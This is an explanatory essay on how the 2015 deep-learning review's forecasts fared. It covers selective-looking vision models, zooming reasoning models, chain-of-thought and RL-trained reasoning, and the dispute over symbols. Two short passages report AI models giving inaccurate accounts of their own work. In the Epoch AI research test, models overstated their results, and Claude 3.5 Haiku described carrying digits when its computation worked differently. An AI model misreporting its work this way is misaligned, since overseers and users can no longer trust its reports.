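Research on vision systems that choose where to look continued. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 such systems published since 2014, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced the first deep-learning version. That version already had the main components of the later ones, including a memory that carries information between glimpses and a policy that chooses the next glimpse. But the most widely used vision systems continued to process the whole image. From 2020 many of them were vision transformers,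 which divide an image into patches, treat the patches like words and apply soft attention to all of them. Soft attention, which had already succeeded in language, thus transformed computer vision too.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, quote the 2015 forecast and write that the idea "has not yet received adequate attention". They argue that processing whole images became standard when images were tiny and is now wasteful. A modest street scene of 900 by 1,600 pixels takes more than 1,800 times as much computation to process as a 28-by-28 digit, even if the network is no larger.

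Their system, AdaptiveNN, first processes a coarse copy of the picture, then repeatedly selects a region to process in detail, updates its internal representation and determines whether to stop. They tested it on 17 benchmarks. On seven popular ones, it matched models that process the whole image while using 4 to 8 times less computation. It used 28 times less to recognise road signs in pictures taken from moving cars, where the sign fills a tiny part of the frame. Large savings at equal accuracy differ from the progress in vision that the review predicted.

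*LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (Rammohan, Yassin and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system in which a small selector network views a low-resolution copy of the input and decides which patches a larger network will process at full resolution. The selector is trained with a policy gradient and receives a bonus for using few patches, but only when the answer is correct. On tasks where the evidence occupies a small area, such as reading traffic signs, the system kept its accuracy with as little as 0.2% of the input.

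ImageNet was harder. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures classified correctly for each of four pretrained starting models. LookWhere is an earlier method whose selector imitates the attention of a pretrained model, without using reinforcement learning.

| Pretrained model | Patches used | All patches | LookThere | LookWhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 10% | 88.0 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
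| SigLIP | 13% | 87.5 | 81.6 | 68.2 |
| MAE | 12% | 86.4 | 78.1 | 67.7 |
| EVA | 8% | 89.9 | 83.0 | 48.3 |

With DINOv2, dropping nine-tenths of the patches lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, and reinforcement learning did no better than imitation. Reinforcement learning did far better than imitation with the other three models, so using rewards to learn where to look helps when a model's own attention is a poor guide. Processing the whole picture still gave the best accuracy in every row.

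FoAViS, which Hassler and colleagues released in October 2026, is the closest match to the kind of system the 2015 review forecast. It has a convolutional network, a recurrent memory and a reinforcement-learning policy for choosing fixations, and it samples the picture more finely at the centre of gaze, as the eye does. Hassler and colleagues built it largely to study human gaze, and they still describe passive, single-pass networks as the standard.

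### Cropping and zooming

The forecast came closest to mainstream success through a method that the review did not describe. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could crop, enlarge and rotate images during its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports that o3 scored 95.7% on V*, a test of questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this ability, scored 66.0%. OpenAI also acknowledged that o3 sometimes cropped images unnecessarily and could misread the crops.

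OpenAI did not publish its method in detail, but a month later *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning could teach a small open model to zoom. At each step the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a box in the image. A program cuts out that region and adds it to the model's input. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and a bonus if it had also zoomed, because at first it seldom zoomed and often chose poor regions. Its V* score rose from 71.2% to 90.1%.

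Two other results in the same comparison make this less striking. A larger model from the same family scored 87.9% without zooming, and a system that followed a hand-written search procedure scored 90.6%. Zooming clearly helps on V*, but systems can benefit from it without learning it by reinforcement.

More seriously, the models may not use what they zoom in on. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Starve to Perceive*, call this problem "lazy perception". They cite one experiment in which models stayed nearly as accurate when blank images replaced their crops, and another in which models still answered correctly after researchers corrupted the results of their zoom commands. They argue that a coarse view of the whole picture, plus general knowledge, is often enough to answer correctly, so training rewards the zoom command whether or not the crop mattered. When they retested DeepEyes with a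 limit of three turns, it scored 83.8% on V*.

To fix this, they shrink every view during training until no single view is enough. This helped less than the diagnosis would suggest. Averaged over their tests, the model scored 64.6, compared with 64.5 for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning.

The case for looking selectively is stronger on harder tests. In *InSight-o3*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about maps and dense charts that require details from several places at once, and o3 answered only 40.8% of them correctly. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to find image regions described in words. With its help, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 61.5%. A gain that large suggests that the cropped regions helped GPT-5-mini answer the questions.

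How well this supports the forecast depends on how literally one reads it. Models that zoom learn from rewards where to look, and the text and crops accumulated in their input serve the same purpose as the RNN's state vector in the house-number reader that Ba and colleagues built. But these models are transformers, and they usually zoom after processing a view of the whole picture, so they add selective looking to passive vision without replacing it. The review was right that reinforcement learning could train a system to choose where to look, but wrong to expect much of the progress in vision to come from this approach. For most of the following decade, the gains came from larger whole-image networks and better pretraining.

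## Reasoning with learned representations, and the dispute over symbols

The models that zoom into photographs choose which parts to crop while they reason in writing about a question. The 2015 review's examples of neural reasoning were far more modest.

### Two lookups and a sort

The system that answered "where is Frodo now?" was a memory network. Weston, Chopra and Bordes built it at Facebook and described it in *Memory Networks* (2014). The network stored each sentence of a story in its own slot and learned to score how well a sentence matched a question. In one story, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. Asked "Where is the milk now?", the network scored every sentence and picked "Joe left the milk". It then searched again using both the question and that sentence, found "Joe travelled to the office", and output "office".

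The network had learned both lookups, but people had set the maximum at two and marked in the training data which sentences supported each answer. Backpropagation can't train an all-or-nothing choice such as picking one sentence, and these labels avoided that problem. The training stories came from a simple simulation and didn't include the name Frodo. The network represented unfamiliar names by the words around them.

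In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network a memory of 128 rows and had it use all of them at once instead of choosing one. Each read returned a weighted average of the rows, as in soft attention. Each write erased part of every row and added something new, again in proportion to learned weights. They gave the network 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and trained it to output the top 16 in order. When they inspected the memory, they found that the network had learned from training alone to use a vector's priority to decide where to write it, and then to read the rows in sequence.

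Graves and colleagues saw their work partly as an answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks could not bind a value to a variable, as a listener does when taking "Mary" as the subject of "Mary spoke to John". LeCun and colleagues went further in the review, writing that the success of neural translation "raises serious doubts" about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions.

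AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2016, was an early combination of learned evaluation and search. One network gave a probability to each possible move in the board game Go, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. A hand-written tree search used the first network to choose which lines of play to explore and the second to help judge the resulting positions. Without search, the move network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program. With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in March it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo combined representation learning with reasoning within a year of the review, but in a game whose rules a programmer can write down completely.

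### Writing out the steps

In their 2021 lecture, Bengio and colleagues used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, effortless thinking (system 1) and deliberate thinking in steps (system 2). They wrote that deep learning did well at system 1 tasks, but that its use for system 2 tasks was "still in its infancy". They expected larger models to be much better, but thought that scaling alone could not overcome some "fundamental deficiencies". They offered mostly questions about how to fix these, such as whether system 1 networks could guide a slower search, as they had in AlphaGo.

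Part of the answer came six months later. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) put eight worked examples in front of each question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Its solution states that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven before giving the answer. On a test of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% without changing its weights.

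A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so to answer immediately, it has to finish the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. Once it has written "six", that number is part of its input, and the next pass can use it. Wei and colleagues tested whether the written steps caused the improvement. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps.

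The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense. The 2021 verdict on scaling therefore holds only in part, because the same large model did badly without the written steps, but the steps helped only at that scale.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Worked examples show a model what reasoning looks like, but don't train it to get answers right. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained with reinforcement learning to reach correct answers, but OpenAI published few details. In January 2025 DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper's clearest experiment, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and used no human-written solutions.

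For each problem in mathematics or programming, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program compared the final result with the known answer, or ran the code on test cases, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. (There was also a reward for using the right format.) The training program then compared each reward *r* with those of the other answers to the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

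Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets *A* = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The method is the same policy gradient that glimpse networks use, except that the action is a whole written answer instead of a place to look.

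On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. During training the chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back and recheck earlier steps, although the reward depended on neither. The chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek reduced those problems in the released model, R1, by first training it on readable examples.

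Researchers then argued about whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or draws out what pretraining had already stored. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given hundreds. A base model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, so on such a problem training may only make a rare success common. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards, although random rewards did little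 for models from other families.

One good reply was that an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Another came from Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025), who checked the reasoning as well as the answers and found that base models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. A third came from *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed on every attempt.

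These results are compatible if short training mostly draws out existing abilities and long training on varied problems can add to them. The distinction matters less for the 2015 forecast than for designing the training, because in both cases the reasoning depends on representations that the model learned in pretraining. The review predicted this combination of learned representations and reasoning.

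### A famous hypothesis falls

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how far this had come by October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, which is still exponential. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured around 2000 that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant *δ* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2 to the power *δn* steps in the worst case.

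A refutation needs an algorithm that runs in 2^*o*(*n*) time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An exponent of √*n*, for example, would be 10 for 100 variables and only 100 for 10,000. *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on 26 October. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a proof checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

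Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version that is now also false, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. The reasoning behind the result is clearly not simple, but it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because an algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still faster than every polynomial.

Research also requires judgement about what to try and what the results mean, and the models of late 2026 are much weaker at this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2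 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, had trouble identifying the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

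One likely reason for the gap is that a program can check proofs, and so can reward good ones millions of times, but no program can reliably tell whether a research idea is promising. Selection may also contribute, since a laboratory can attempt many open problems and announce only the ones its models solve, while Epoch AI drew its November tasks from its own work.

### What happened to symbols

The review's last clause, on replacing the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on vectors, was its most contested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, 2022) that the review closed by "calling not for reconciliation but for outright replacement". Later that year, he called the ending "an attack on symbols" in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like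 AI*. The word "replace" supports his reading, as does a 2015 talk in which Hinton compared symbols to the aether, the substance physicists once wrongly thought carried light. The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021) reported that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton still expected neural networks to overcome their shortcomings without help from symbolic AI.

Whether LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were right depends on whether one looks for symbols inside the network, in the chain of thought or in outside tools.

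Inside the network, computation clearly relies on vectors rather than symbolic rules. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one, a symbolic procedure that its calculation had not followed. Marcus objects that the vector a network assigns to each word is itself a kind of symbol, much like the binary code for a letter. That may be so, but he also says that symbol manipulation requires processing symbols with algebraic rules that apply regardless of how similar a new case is to familiar ones, and the network's two pathways are a poor match for that.

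Reasoning models write thousands of words, numbers and equations in their chains of thought, and these are symbols on anyone's definition. But the network chooses each token by operations on vectors, and no built-in rule stops it from writing an invalid step. This is close to what LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022, that a system could learn to manipulate symbols without built-in machinery for it. Marcus replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He accepted that such learning was possible but wrote that the systems of the time had not managed it reliably, and cited a Google model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Reasoning models can now do such multiplications by writing out the steps, so LeCun and Browning were right that much of this skill can be learned. They had also conceded that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation, which is in tension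 with the last line of the review.

Some researchers want to remove the written symbols too. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta (2024), including Weston, who worked on memory networks, did so in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Normally a model turns its final vector into a token and reads that token back in. Their system, Coconut, feeds the vector back in directly, so it can keep several possible next steps open instead of committing to a single word. On logic puzzles where planning ahead helps, a small model trained this way got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% when the model wrote out its reasoning. It did worse than written reasoning on school arithmetic, with 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

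Other systems pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. One of them, the 27-million-weight Hierarchical Reasoning Model, drew attention in 2025 for its scores on ARC-AGI visual puzzles, but the test's organisers found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well when substituted for it. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on recursive reasoning that Bengio co-wrote. Reasoning purely in vectors is the most literal version of what the review called for, but so far the strongest published reasoning results have come from models that write their steps down.

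The clause has fared worst in outside tools. Lean manipulates symbolic expressions by rules, and so does the Python code that models write and run to check a calculation. Marcus claimed vindication in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) because both models did better when they could run code. He repeated the claim after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, mostly IF-THEN conditions, and concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

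Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against hand-built parts in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Sutton recommended learning and search, so his argument doesn't count against AlphaGo's tree search. It also doesn't count for much against Lean, which contains the rules of logic but no advice on how to find a proof. It applies better to hundreds of hand-written conditions, which may become unnecessary as models improve.

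Marcus's evidence is therefore uneven. Proof checkers and code interpreters do exact work that networks still do less reliably, and replacing them would have been a mistake. The conditions in Claude Code show only that engineers put ordinary software around a model, as they do in almost every product that uses one. The same software would have been of little use around GPT-3.
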